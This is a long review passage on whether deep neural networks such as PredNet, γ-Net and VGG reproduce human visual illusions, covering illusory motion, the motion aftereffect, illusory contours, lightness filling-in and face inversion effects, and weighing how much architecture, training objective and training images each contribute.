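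Lotter and colleagues' network predicted rotating faces best when training counted only the bottom layer's errors, and much worse when it counted every layer's errors equally. The higher layers of the best version therefore learned only to help predict pixels, whereas in predictive coding theory every level reduces its own error. This difference matters for comparing the network with the brain. The networks in the illusion studies that follow also minimised the error in the predicted pixels.

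PredNet combines an objective, predicting the next frame, with an architecture that passes errors upwards. To separate the two, Lotter and colleagues trained a control network with the same layout that passed up each layer's activity instead of its error. Its mean squared error on the faces was 0.0180, compared with 0.0152 for PredNet and 0.125 for copying the last frame. Most of the gain over copying therefore did not depend on passing errors upwards.

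PredNet attracted vision scientists because it resembled the brain in ways it had not been trained to. *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2018) reports that PredNet's units respond in a burst when an object appears and again when it disappears, as many cortical cells do. The units also respond less to long bars than to short ones, and removing the feedback from the layer above weakens this effect. The next section discusses PredNet's responses to contours that are not in the image.

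### Rotation in a still picture

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained PredNet on about 530,000 frames of video from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World. In a first test with real rotation, they gave the network 20 frames of a turning propeller, which was not in its training video, and it correctly predicted that the rotation would continue in the same direction.

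They then gave it 20 identical copies of Rotating Snakes. The network predicted a 21st frame, used that prediction as input to predict a 22nd, and did the same for a 23rd. The right answer was the same picture each time. To detect movement, the researchers ran the predicted frames through an optical flow program, which estimates how far each part of a picture has shifted between frames. The ring rotated in the direction people see. In a picture with four rings, which people see turning some clockwise and some anticlockwise, each ring also turned in the direction people see. Control pictures with the same shapes and colours, in which people see no motion, produced only small shifts that did not form a rotation.

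In the four-ring picture, the network predicted an average shift of only 0.081 pixels per frame, compared with 0.013 for the control, and the researchers enlarged the arrows 180 times to show it. People seem to need some change on the retina to see the illusion, such as an eye movement or the picture's sudden appearance, but the network predicted rotation after 20 frames without any change. Watanabe and colleagues also note that the network predicted rotation in all four rings at once, whereas people don't see it in the ring they look at directly, and that the speed people see varies from moment to moment.

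They nevertheless saw support for the idea that predictive coding is one basis of motion illusions. The experiment can't establish that, because it tested no other architecture trained on the same videos, such as the control that passes on activity instead of errors. A follow-up by Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, extended the test to 1,500 images and reported that the networks clearly separated the illusions from ordinary photographs and paintings.

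### Ten more copies of the network

Kirubeswaran and Storrs repeated the test with a network trained by Watanabe's group. The network again predicted that the coloured snakes would rotate in the direction people see and that the control would stay still. It also predicted the direction people see for a coloured version of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, an older pattern made of smooth gradients, but it predicted no rotation for the greyscale snakes.

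Three further tests looked for signs that the network produces the illusion as people do. The results were mixed:

- **Pairs of bars.** With only two neighbouring elements on a grey background, the network predicted significant motion for three of the four coloured pairs and two of the four grey ones. All five went in the human direction.
- **Response delays.** If the illusion came from slower processing of some elements, units in the network's first layer should respond later to some bars than to others. Every unit group responded as soon as the bar appeared, so there was no simple delay of the kind that Conway and colleagues found in macaque cells.
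- **Gradients.** For a bar that fades from one colour to another, the direction people see depends on which end is brighter, whatever the background. The network always predicted motion towards the end with the higher contrast against the background, so changing the background could reverse its prediction.

Kirubeswaran and Storrs then trained ten more networks with the same architecture, objective and videos but different initial random weights. Four predicted rotation of the coloured snakes in the direction humans see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or none. For the Fraser-Wilcox pattern, four predicted clockwise rotation and four anticlockwise. None predicted rotation of the greyscale snakes, and neither did ten further networks trained on greyscale video.

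The preference for the human direction is weak evidence. If each network that rotates the snakes were equally likely to turn them either way, at least four of five would match people 19% of the time. The bar pairs look even closer to chance. Across the eight pairs and ten networks, 27 of the 48 significant results went in the human direction and 21 went against it.

People also vary in how they see illusory motion. In the 1979 study that introduced the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it in the opposite direction to the majority or saw it alternate. But the greyscale snakes work on people and failed on every network, so individual differences can't explain that mismatch. The networks also showed no consistent pattern across the tests, as they might if some were more susceptible than others.

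The objective, architecture and training images cannot by themselves explain PredNet's illusion, because all three were the same in the ten copies and different random starting weights were enough to produce, reverse or remove it. Better training might not make the illusion more reliable, since the networks that predicted video better had a slight tendency to show less illusory motion. Similarly, the 17-layer denoiser in the previous section removed noise better than smaller networks but had weaker illusions.

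The measured motion might also come partly from the readout. Kirubeswaran and Storrs suggest that the network may lose low-contrast parts of the picture sooner than high-contrast ones as it extrapolates. A gradient would then fade from one end, and an optical flow program would register the fading as movement. This might explain the gradient results, but not why the greyscale snakes stayed still.

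### Illusions designed by a network

A stricter test is whether a network can find new illusions. Sinapayen and Watanabe, in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, used PredNet to evaluate patterns from a second program, which generates images of concentric bands, changes them at random and keeps the ones that score best. The score is 0.7 times a measure of how well the predicted motions line up plus 0.3 times a measure of their strength. The program stops when the score reaches 0.8.

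The search often produced a pattern close to the Fraser-Wilcox illusion without being given it. In March 2025 Sinapayen and Watanabe showed 293 people ten images: two existing illusions, seven generated patterns expected to move and one generated control. They asked whether each image appeared to move, in what way and how strongly, and report that the generated illusions worked on people.

This is a prediction about human vision, but people's judgments also helped shape the score. Earlier scoring rules had produced images in which the network predicted motion but the researchers saw none, so PredNet alone was not a reliable guide to what people would see. The researchers revised the rule by trial and error and fixed the layout of the images in advance, using alternating bands like those of Rotating Snakes. Some of the patterns came from a network trained on greyscale video, which makes the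 failure of similar networks on the greyscale snakes more puzzling.

### Motion networks with simulated eye movements

Other networks are trained with supervision to estimate motion directly, using data that give the true movement of every pixel, rather than to predict future frames. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten such networks on Rotating Snakes. To imitate eye movements, they shifted the whole picture by 15 to 120 pixels between frames. They scored each network's motion estimates against an ideal anticlockwise rotation, with 1 for motion in the same direction everywhere, 0 for unrelated motion and −1 for the reverse.

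Nearly all the networks estimated real rotation correctly, but most scored close to 0 on the illusion. The exception was Dual, a network modelled on the human motion system. Its estimates partly matched the direction humans see in the greyscale and blue-yellow snakes, mostly after small simulated eye movements, but often went the wrong way for the red-green snakes. It scored near 0 on the control pictures.

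Dual has two channels. One contains motion detectors like those in the primary visual cortex and uses only brightness. The other learns to detect the motion of more complex features. A recurrent stage then combines the signals across the image. To separate the effects of architecture from those of training images, Rosario and colleagues retrained two other networks on Dual's data, including ME-Attention, which is similar to Dual but lacks the second channel. Both matched people much less well than Dual. Retraining Dual after removing either channel or parts of the training data also weakened the match substantially. The match almost disappeared without the videos of untextured objects and of objects with shiny or other non-matte surfaces.

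The architecture and the training images both matter in this case. The objective, estimating true motion, stayed the same, so the experiment can't show how much it contributes. The experiment does show that a network can partly reproduce the greyscale illusion without learning to predict frames. Dual's match is still inconsistent, and it failed on a related pattern, the central drift illusion.

### A still object in the wrong place

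People who watch a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it see the rocks drift upwards, an illusion called the motion aftereffect. The usual explanation, which *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* summarises, is that cells sensitive to downward motion become less responsive while people watch the waterfall, so cells tuned to other directions respond relatively more strongly when the motion stops.

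The aftereffect also changes where things appear to be. After rightward motion, a still object looks slightly further left. Apparent drift may cause some of this shift, but probably not all of it. *Spatiotopic perceptual maps in humans* describes experiments in which researchers moved a test pattern just enough to cancel its apparent drift. The position shift vanished when the pattern was at the same place as the earlier motion only on the retina, but remained when it was at the same place in the outside world.

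The aftereffect is a useful test because viewers perceive the same image in two different positions. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used it to compare people, monkeys and networks in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position…*. The study later appeared in *Current Biology*.

The test images were 40 grey pictures of objects such as a car, a face or an apple on natural backgrounds. Each appeared for a tenth of a second, and participants then clicked where the centre of the object had been. One group of 35 people did only this. Two other groups of 22 first watched stripes drift right or left for 30 seconds, and for 3 more seconds before every picture. Compared with the first group's clicks, the average click was 0.20° of visual angle further left after rightward motion and 0.13° further right after leftward motion. The clicks' vertical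 positions did not change.

The researchers also used electrodes to record from the object-sensitive inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. They fitted a weighted sum of the neurons' responses to predict the objects' true positions when there was no adapting motion, then applied the same weights to responses recorded after 3 seconds of drifting stripes. The estimated positions shifted 0.71° to the left after rightward motion and 0.14° to the right after leftward motion, but the second shift was not statistically significant.

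The neural result is clear for only one direction. The human result is consistent in both, but the groups contained different people, and the significance tests treated the 40 images as the sample. If one group happened to click slightly further left than another, the difference would appear in every image and look reliable. Such a bias is less likely to explain the whole effect because the shifts were opposite after the two directions, but testing the same people in every condition would be better.

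### Networks without an aftereffect

Yakubovskaya and colleagues examined nine networks. Seven process each picture independently, so earlier pictures cannot affect their output. To make these networks' responses depend on earlier input, the researchers reduced each unit's activity over time, as if it were tiring, at rates taken from the monkey recordings. The other two networks process sequences. SlowFast learned to label human actions in videos and has filters that span several frames. ConvRNN learned to recognise objects in still photographs, and its recurrent connections carry activity from one moment to the next.

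The table gives the difference between the positions estimated after leftward and after rightward motion. A positive value is in the human direction.

| System | Training | Source of history | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT neurons | | | 0.84° |
| SlowFast | Action labels, video | Filters across frames | 0.019° |
| ResNet-18 | Object labels, still images | Added fatigue | 0.0018° |
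| SimCLR ResNet-50 | No labels, still images | Added fatigue | 0.0012° |
| VGG-16 | Object labels, still images | Added fatigue | 0.0006° |
| ViT-L32 | Object labels, still images | Added fatigue | 0.0003° |
| AlexNet | Object labels, still images | Added fatigue | −0.0002° |
| ConvRNN | Object labels, still images | Recurrent connections | −0.0016° |

The networks contained information about position. Without adaptation, horizontal positions estimated from VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.84 with the true ones, compared with about 0.60 for the IT neurons.

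Added fatigue failed to shift the networks' position estimates consistently to either side because the researchers drew each unit's rate of fatigue at random, with no link to the positions it prefers. Suppose position is read from two units, one that prefers objects on the left and one that prefers objects on the right. If rightward motion fatigues the second unit more, the estimate moves left. Across many units with random rates, these errors largely cancel. The networks' estimates still became less accurate, by about as much as the monkeys' did.

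SlowFast's average shift was 0.019° in the human direction, about 6% of the human effect. The standard deviation across the 40 images was 0.024°, which puts the average about five standard errors above zero. An earlier conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, reported that SlowFast did show a bias similar to that of the IT neurons, so the conclusion about this network may depend on details such as how the researchers presented the video or which layer they read. *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), a York University release carried by Neuroscience News, goes too far in describing the flexibility as completely absent.

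Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar (2026) report that video networks roughly match how responses to duration in inferior temporal (IT) cortex depend on earlier stimuli (*IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History, and Video ANNs Qualitatively Approximate This*).

Yakubovskaya and colleagues also used the monkey data to learn how adaptation transforms IT responses, then applied the same transformation to the features of VGG-16 and two other networks. The estimated positions now shifted in the same direction as human perception. The networks' features can therefore express the illusion, but because the transformation was learned from the recordings, this test can't explain why a visual system would develop it.

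### State, objective or still images?

An invented example shows why all three might be needed. Suppose a motion sensor reports the true motion plus an error that drifts slowly, and the true motion averages zero over time. An observer trained to report true motion does best to keep a running estimate of the error and subtract it. Suppose that every tenth of a second, it moves the estimate 5% of the way towards the latest reading. After 3 seconds of motion at speed *v*, the estimate is

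(1 − 0.95³⁰)*v* ≈ 0.79*v*

A still object then seems to move backwards at 0.79*v*. The aftereffect disappears if the observer has no state that lasts from one moment to the next, because it then has nothing to subtract. It also disappears if the objective is to report the raw reading, which requires no subtraction, or if the observer trains only on still images or with an error that never drifts, because it then can't learn how fast to update.

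Each network that Yakubovskaya and colleagues tested lacked at least one of these ingredients. ConvRNN has a lasting state but trained on still images. SlowFast trained on video, but its filters cover only a limited stretch of frames, and training it to name actions does little to reward correcting for past motion. PredNet, an obvious addition, has a lasting state and trains on video without labels, but Watanabe and colleagues trained it on sequences of 20 frames at 30 frames per second, or two thirds of a second. Kirubeswaran and Storrs reset its memory to zero before each sequence. That training does not reward carrying information over the 3 seconds of the adaptation.

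Yakubovskaya and colleagues suspect that the networks lack an interaction between motion and form channels, and units whose sensitivity depends on their history. They also recommend new training objectives. Combining all these changes in one network might produce the illusion, but it wouldn't show which change was responsible.

A better experiment would train separate versions of one recurrent architecture on long videos to predict the next frame, name the action or locate objects. For comparison, another version would train on still images, repeated to fill the same time. Each version would need perhaps ten copies with different random weights, because the ten PredNets differed so much. The researchers would then show every copy the drifting stripes and the 40 pictures, and check for opposite shifts after the two directions of motion.

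If only the networks trained on video shifted, training on still images would probably explain why the others did not. If the shift also depended on the task the video networks were trained on, the objective would matter too. If no network shifted, the next step would be to add a motion channel like Dual's and retrain the networks. For any network that did shift, resetting its internal state between the stripes and the picture would test whether the illusion depends on that state.

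## Contours and surfaces that are not in the image

To reproduce the motion aftereffect, a network seems to need an internal state that lasts from one moment to the next. It may also need one to reproduce some illusions in still pictures. People see edges and bright surfaces where a picture is blank, and several research groups have argued that a network reproduces them only if its signals can travel sideways or backward as well as forward. These illusions are the strongest case for architecture as the source of human-like vision.

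### What people add to a picture

In the Kanizsa square, four black discs sit at the corners of an imaginary square, each with a wedge cut out like Pac-Man. When the wedges face inwards, most people see a white square with sharp edges, slightly brighter than the white around it. The square disappears when the wedges face outwards. Vision scientists call the discs inducers and the edges illusory contours.

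An abutting grating is a field of parallel lines cut along a curve, with one part shifted so that its lines fall between the lines of the other. People see a clear boundary along the cut, though only the ends of the lines mark it.

Filling-in is the spread of brightness from an edge across a uniform area. *A cortical edge-integration model of object-based lightness computation* (2014) describes a theory in which the visual system registers steps in log luminance at edges and adds them up along paths through the image. In the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusion, two areas of equal luminance meet at a border made of a sharp step between two gentle ramps. In doublings of luminance, the changes across the border might be −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2, which add up to 0. A system that registers only the sharp step gets a total of +0.4, so it computes the far side as 32% lighter. People also see that side as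 lighter.

A feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, has trouble with such figures. Each unit in an early layer responds to a small patch of the image, and a unit whose patch lies between two inducers gets the same input as it would from a blank page. Units in later layers cover the whole figure, but they can't change the early layers' activity in the gap. In 2018 Baker and colleagues trained AlexNet, a feedforward network, to tell thin Kanizsa shapes from fat ones. People's judgments depended on the region between the inducers, whereas the network's depended on which way the inducers pointed.

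*A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception of abutting grating illusory contours* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons in the brain's first two visual areas stop responding to illusory contours when the inducers are too far apart, though people still see the contours. Damage to higher visual areas permanently impairs perception of these contours. Both findings suggest that higher areas, whose neurons cover more of the image, help the brain perceive the contours by sending signals back to lower areas.

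### Three units in a row

Suppose three units detect horizontal edges at neighbouring positions, one on a left inducer, one in the gap and one on a right inducer. Their forward signals are 1, 0 and 1. Suppose also that the units have sideways connections, so that at each step a unit's activity is its forward signal plus a quarter of its neighbours' previous activity.

| Step | Left | Gap | Right |
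|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Settled | 1.14 | 0.57 | 1.14 |

With only the left inducer, the gap unit settles at 0.29. A readout with a threshold of 0.4 would therefore detect an edge between two aligned inducers but not beside a single one.

Signals between neighbours weaken with distance. If the gap were five units wide, the signal would take three steps to reach the middle and would arrive at about 0.03. Feedback avoids this because a higher unit can add up the activity of the whole row and send a quarter of the total back to every position. Each unit in the gap then receives 0.5 after one round trip, however wide the gap is.

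Neither kind of loop is strictly necessary. The settled activity of the gap unit equals 2/7 of the left signal plus 8/7 of its own plus 2/7 of the right, and a feedforward unit with those three weights would produce it in one step. Loops let a network combine distant signals through a few short connections instead of many long ones, but a feedforward network with enough reach could combine them too. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes work by Doshi and colleagues in which AlexNet, which has no loops, could join separate pieces of a contour. Doshi adds that this doesn't make recurrence unimportant.

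### Switching off the feedback

Lotter and colleagues found that units in the video-prediction network PredNet respond to illusory contours with timing similar to that of cells in monkey cortex, but they did not examine any decision or picture the network produced. Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021) later tested the role of feedback in illusory contours directly, in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*.

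Pang and colleagues built a network of three layers, in which the lower two also receive a prediction of their activity from the layer above. Leaving out one term for the moment, the update for those two layers at each step is

new activity = *β* × forward signal + *λ* × feedback prediction + (1 − *β* − *λ*) × old activity

With *β* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.1, the values they used, a unit with a forward signal of 0 and a constant prediction of 1 settles at 1/3. If *λ* is 0, it settles at 0. The omitted term, with weight *α*, adjusts each layer to predict the layer below more accurately.

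The network first learned to reconstruct small natural photographs, then to tell real squares from sets of four randomly rotated inducers. It never saw all four inducers facing inwards or all four facing outwards until the test. On the first pass, it gave inward-facing inducers almost no chance of being a square. After 100 steps, the average probability was 0.478 for inward-facing inducers and 0.201 for outward-facing ones. Three feedforward networks, two of them with about as many weights as the full network, stayed at 0.002 or 0.003.

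The feedforward scores are weak evidence. These networks had learned to label pictures of inducers as "not a square", so they were correct to give a Kanizsa figure, which is a picture of inducers, the same label. They had also trained on labelled photographs, while the feedback network had trained by reconstruction, so the networks differed in objective as well as architecture.

A more informative measure uses the reconstructed picture. The researchers compared pixels just inside the edges of the imaginary square with pixels just outside, which have the same brightness in the original. When the inducers were dark, the reconstruction made the inside brighter than the outside by about 0.02 of the full range. This is much less than the 0.3 to 0.6 for a real square, but 5 to 10 times the difference for the control figures.

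Setting *λ* to 0 removed the illusion from both the classifications and the reconstructed pictures. This is the cleanest evidence for architecture, because only the feedback was missing and the weights, training objective and training images were the same. But the network may have come to rely on feedback and failed without it, so Pang and colleagues also trained networks without feedback from the start. These didn't show the illusion either.

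The *α* term had the opposite effect. Removing it increased the brightness difference, and strengthening it weakened the illusion. Both terms reduce prediction error in predictive coding theory, but only one produces the illusion, and the *α* term pulls the network back towards the actual image. Pang and colleagues therefore suggest that other kinds of feedback networks may also produce the illusion.

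Feedback alone did not produce the illusion. With the architecture and reconstruction objective held fixed, whether the illusion appeared depended on the training images. Networks trained only on natural photographs showed the brightness difference, even though they had never been shown an inducer. When the same architecture was trained only on squares and inducers, it responded the same way to inward- and outward-facing inducers.

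It is less clear that the training objective matters. Pang and colleagues added feedback connections to an 11-layer VGG network whose forward weights came from training to classify photographs, and trained only the new connections to reconstruct. This network also showed the brightness difference, though the effect faded after some steps. *Illusions as Features* reports that edge-like patterns appeared inside the Kanizsa square when robust recognition networks were run generatively. With Rubin's vase, which people see as either a vase or two faces, the patterns looked like faces when the network had trained on faces and like vases when it had trained on ordinary objects.

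### The tilt illusion in a contour detector

A striped disc looks tilted slightly away from a striped surround if the two sets of stripes differ by about 30°, and slightly towards it if they differ by about 60°. In *Recurrent neural circuits for contour detection*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2020) investigated why people have this tilt illusion. They inserted recurrent modules into VGG16, a feedforward network already trained to classify photographs. In each module, neighbouring units or units in higher layers first suppress a unit's activity, then strengthen what remains. The network, γ-Net, runs this cycle eight times per image.

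The γ-Net learned to find the outlines of objects in 200 photographs, as did BDCN, a leading feedforward detector built on the same VGG16. With extra training images made by altering the originals, both did about as well as people, scoring 0.802 and 0.806 against 0.803. The score, F1, combines the share of true outlines found with the share of reported outlines that are correct. With less training data, the γ-Net was much better, needing only a tenth of the unaltered photographs to match BDCN trained on all of them.

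Linsley and colleagues looked for the illusion by training a small decoder to read a grating's orientation from each network's output, using gratings without a contrasting surround. They then tested the decoder on gratings with surrounds at other angles. The γ-Net's errors followed the human pattern of repulsion and attraction, but BDCN's didn't. Although the two networks shared a starting point and training photographs, BDCN also had a different objective, which scored predictions from several layers instead of one.

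Comparing the γ-Net with versions that have parts removed avoids that difference. The full illusion did not appear in a version that ran for only one step, or in one with separate weights for each of its eight steps, which amounts to a deeper feedforward network. Only the complete network and a version with long sideways connections but no feedback showed both repulsion and attraction. A version whose sideways connections reached only neighbouring positions showed repulsion but no attraction.

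The researchers then tried to correct the illusion by keeping the decoder fixed and training the γ-Net to give the true orientation of the central grating, whatever the surround. A control copy had the same extra training on single gratings, which cause no illusion. Both copies became worse at finding objects' outlines in photographs, but the corrected copy declined more. The difference across the 200 test photographs was about one standard deviation, so if the differences followed a bell curve, the control did better on roughly five photographs in six. The corrected copy marked more low-level edges, such as those of textures, and fewer outlines of objects.

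Linsley and colleagues conclude that the tilt illusion is a by-product of connections that help to find objects. Their results support this, but the correction may simply have changed more weights than the control training did, and they don't report how far the weights moved. They also compared only one network of each kind, so the large number of photographs doesn't show that other trained copies would differ in the same way.

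The correction also shows that the architecture can produce the illusion but does not have to, because a network with the same connections gave the true orientation after training with a different objective.

### Feedback and filter size for abutting gratings

Zhang and colleagues designed ICPNet to recognise digits drawn as abutting gratings. They trained it on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on versions in which only a shift in the lines marked the digit's outline. In an earlier study of 109 networks, nearly all scored little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

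ICPNet combines several ideas from the visual cortex, which the researchers added one at a time. The table averages their results over four line directions and splits the line spacings into two groups, because accuracy depended heavily on spacing.

| Version | Lines 4, 8 or 12 pixels apart | Lines 6, 10 or 14 pixels apart |
|---|---|---|
| Small filters, forward only | 23% | 16% |
| Larger filters | 20% | 22% |
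| Feedback added | 23% | 31% |
| Input filters at several scales added | 18% | 90% |
| Attention module added | 27% | 97% |
| Edge-detection objective added | 52% | 94% |

Every version scored above 99% on the ordinary digits, so the differences come from the illusory ones. Feedback helped, but the input filters, which are purely feedforward, helped far more. Zhang and colleagues did not test those filters without feedback, so the two may work well only together.

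In the last row, the training objective changes but the images stay the same. The network had to draw the outlines in each image as well as name the digit, and its accuracy nearly doubled at the difficult spacings. The correct outlines came from another network trained on photographs, so this version also indirectly gained some knowledge of natural images.

The difficult spacings are all multiples of 4, and none of the easy ones are. People's perception of these contours also varies with spacing, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but there is no obvious reason for it to alternate like this. The pattern looks more like a side effect of how ICPNet's filters skip pixels. ICPNet's accuracy shows that it can extract the digit, but not that it does so by using anything like a perceived contour.

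### Fragmented objects and the amount of training data

Networks without special connections can also learn to join fragments if they train on enough images. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 people with 1,038 models, 528 of them trained by other groups. The task was to identify an everyday object from 12 options after seeing its outline for a fifth of a second. The outline was broken into either short line segments that followed it or directionless dots, and the number of pieces varied from 12% to 100% of the maximum.

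Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted a curve to accuracy as the number of pieces varied, for the people and for the 528 existing models. They tested models both with their original outputs and with a new readout trained on 120 fragmented images. The table gives the curves' values at three points. Guessing would score 8%.

| Pieces shown | People | Models, new readout | Models, original outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
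| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

People and most models were nearly perfect on whole outlines and colour photographs. With few pieces, the models with a new readout did as well as people, but more pieces helped these models much less than they helped people. Without a new readout, the commercial text-and-image model GPT-4o did nearly as well as people.

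Across all 1,038 models, training set size correlated with accuracy at 0.81 and accounted for about two thirds of the variance. Computation per image correlated with accuracy at 0.33. Architecture families mattered less on average than either factor. Models with larger training sets also gained more from line segments than from dots, as people do, which suggests that they were using the direction of the segments.

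The researchers conclude that networks can learn contour integration from data without built-in lateral connections. They are right for this task, because feedforward models learned it. But the comparison provides little evidence of how much recurrent connections help, because CORnet-S, which supplied 30 of the models, is the only one of the 13 families known for them. Other factors also varied across the full set, since models trained on billions of images often differed in objective as well.

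The amount of data required is also a problem for this account of human vision. Only models trained on around 5 billion images approached human accuracy. A person who took in three new views a second for 16 hours a day would need about 79 years to see that many. The γ-Net's advantage with few photographs suggests that the right connections could reduce the amount of data needed.

One of Lonnqvist and colleagues' experiments did hold the architecture fixed. They trained copies of ResNet-18, a feedforward network, on ordinary photographs, with or without fragmented versions of them. Training on fragments improved recognition of fragmented objects and made the networks rely more on shape than on texture, but slightly reduced their accuracy on colour photographs.

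### Rebuilding surfaces from edges

The training objective may also explain filling-in. In *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) trained autoencoders to reconstruct photographs from their edges alone. The networks reproduced a wide range of lightness illusions, including some that researchers had attributed to inferences about lighting and three-dimensional shape. Saha and colleagues propose that these illusions are by-products of filling in surfaces from edge signals.

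In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating the Role of Edge-to-Surface Reconstruction as a Unifying Explanation*, Saha and Alvarez (2024) asked 59 people to match the brightness of discs seen in dark or light haze. A U-Net trained to restore images from their edges made errors in the same direction as the participants' errors. It also reproduced the snake illusion and the Kanizsa square, provided that the edge was lighter on the same side all the way round the illusory surface. People can still see the outline of a Kanizsa square when some inducers are black and others white on a grey background, so this mechanism may explain the square's brightness better than its contour.

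The U-Net fills in surfaces without loops, so filling-in doesn't require them. Its input contains information about a surface only at the edges, so the objective forces it to fill in the interior. The denoisers that Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested received every pixel, and their illusions were often the opposite of human ones. But the U-Net and the denoisers differed in architecture as well as objective. A direct test would be to train one U-Net on full images and another on edges, then show both the same illusions.

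Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, kept the architecture and the objective fixed. They used a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Starting from one trained network, they continued training on either 100,000 natural photographs or scrambled versions that kept much of the texture but destroyed the objects. They then hid the gaps between the inducers of 20 Kanizsa-like figures and measured how well the reconstructed edges matched the expected contours. The F1 score was 0.52 after training on natural photographs and 0.26 after training on scrambled ones.

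Training on scrambled photographs also changed which shape the network completed. Li and colleagues hid one side of a cross. Extending the nearby edges would complete it with a straight side, while matching the opposite side would add another arm. The network trained on natural photographs tended to restore the arm, and the one trained on scrambled photographs drew the straight side. Each version was trained only once, and both started from a network already trained on natural images, so the experiment shows how training images change completion, not how completion first develops.

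These feedforward results also differ from the Kanizsa illusion in that the networks had to fill in something they had not received. Li and colleagues hid the gaps, and Saha and colleagues supplied only edges. A person looking at a Kanizsa square can see that the gap is blank but sees an edge there anyway. Pang and colleagues' network also received the blank pixels, and its feedback altered them in the reconstruction. Of these studies, theirs is the closest to the human illusion, and its effect depended on both the feedback connections and training on natural images.

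## Upside-down and hollow faces

Faces help separate the effects of the training objective from those of the architecture, because researchers can train the same architecture either to identify people or to name objects. People also make several well-studied errors with faces, two of which depend on the picture's orientation.

### What people get wrong

People find most objects, such as cups, a little harder to recognise upside down, but they find faces much harder. Yin described this face inversion effect in 1969. Psychologists often attribute it to configural processing, in which people use the relations among features, such as the distance between the eyes, as well as the features themselves. Those relations are hard to make out in an inverted face.

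The Thatcher illusion, which Thompson published in 1980, also depends on orientation. A portrait with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright, but the change is hard to notice when the whole picture is upside down.

The third error is about depth. *Depth Perception and the Hollow Face Illusion* (Kubie, 2013) describes a photograph of the inside of a mask of Albert Einstein. The nose is the part furthest from the camera, but most people see an ordinary face with its nose pointing towards them.

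### Learning to tell people apart

*Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tests networks of one architecture, trained on different tasks, for known peculiarities of human face recognition. Networks trained to identify faces did worse on upside-down faces. They were also less accurate with faces from races that were rare in their training, as people are with races they seldom meet. Networks trained to name objects showed neither effect.

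Networks trained on different tasks are usually trained on different images too. To control for this, Dobs and colleagues trained other networks both to name objects and to detect faces, with as much exposure to faces as the identity networks had. These networks still lacked the human effects, which suggests that a network with this architecture has to learn to tell faces apart, beyond being exposed to many of them.

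In two more controls, a network trained to tell cars apart did worse with inverted cars, and networks trained to identify inverted faces did worse with upright faces. The objective seems to determine whether there is an inversion effect, and the orientation of the training images determines its direction.

Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, held the architecture and the objective fixed and varied only the number of images. They trained 1,224 copies of VGG-16 to identify upright White adults, using from 2 to 300,000 photographs. They then tested whether the networks could tell if two new photographs showed the same person. The score is the probability that a network rates a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows how much inversion lowered that score for White faces.

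| Training photographs | Loss from inversion |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.001 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.006 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.180 |

The inversion effect grew mostly because recognition of upright faces improved, while recognition of inverted ones levelled off at a low score. Children develop in much the same way. Some growth is inevitable, because a network that can't recognise upright faces can't do much worse on inverted ones. For the same reason, a finding that object-trained networks lack the effect is hard to interpret unless they recognise upright faces fairly well.

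Guy and colleagues conclude that experience alone can produce the specialisation. However, they trained all their networks to identify people, so the experiment shows the effect of experience only when identification is the task. They cite evidence that the task matters for people too, because adults who see many faces of another age group without having to tell them apart don't get better at recognising them.

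### Object-trained networks that show the effect

In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion. They took five architectures already trained to name objects, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer to sort photographs into faces and objects. Inverting a face made all five 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to classify it as a face, while inverting objects did not reduce accuracy.

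In a second experiment, they trained the same architectures on a smaller set of photographs from which assistants had removed people and animals. Four of the five again did 6 to 18 points worse with inverted faces.

This is an inversion effect in detecting faces, whereas the classic human effect is in recognising whose face it is. The last layer learned to detect faces from ordinary photographs, in which most faces are upright, so it is unsurprising that it detects inverted ones less well. The result shows that features learned from objects can support an orientation-dependent face detector. It doesn't contradict Dobs and colleagues' finding about identity.

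The size of the effect is harder to compare with people's. Zhao and colleagues report 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations, below the 0.24 to 0.37 found in one human study, but the effect calculated from their test statistics is larger. With 300 upright and 300 inverted faces, the effect size is the *t* statistic times √(2/300), which for the network VGG11 is 6.43 × 0.082, or 0.53. The published figure of 0.15 looks like the standard deviation rather than the effect size. The *t* statistics give effects of 0.39 to 0.53 for the five networks, larger than the human ones, though the tasks differ too much for the comparison to mean much.

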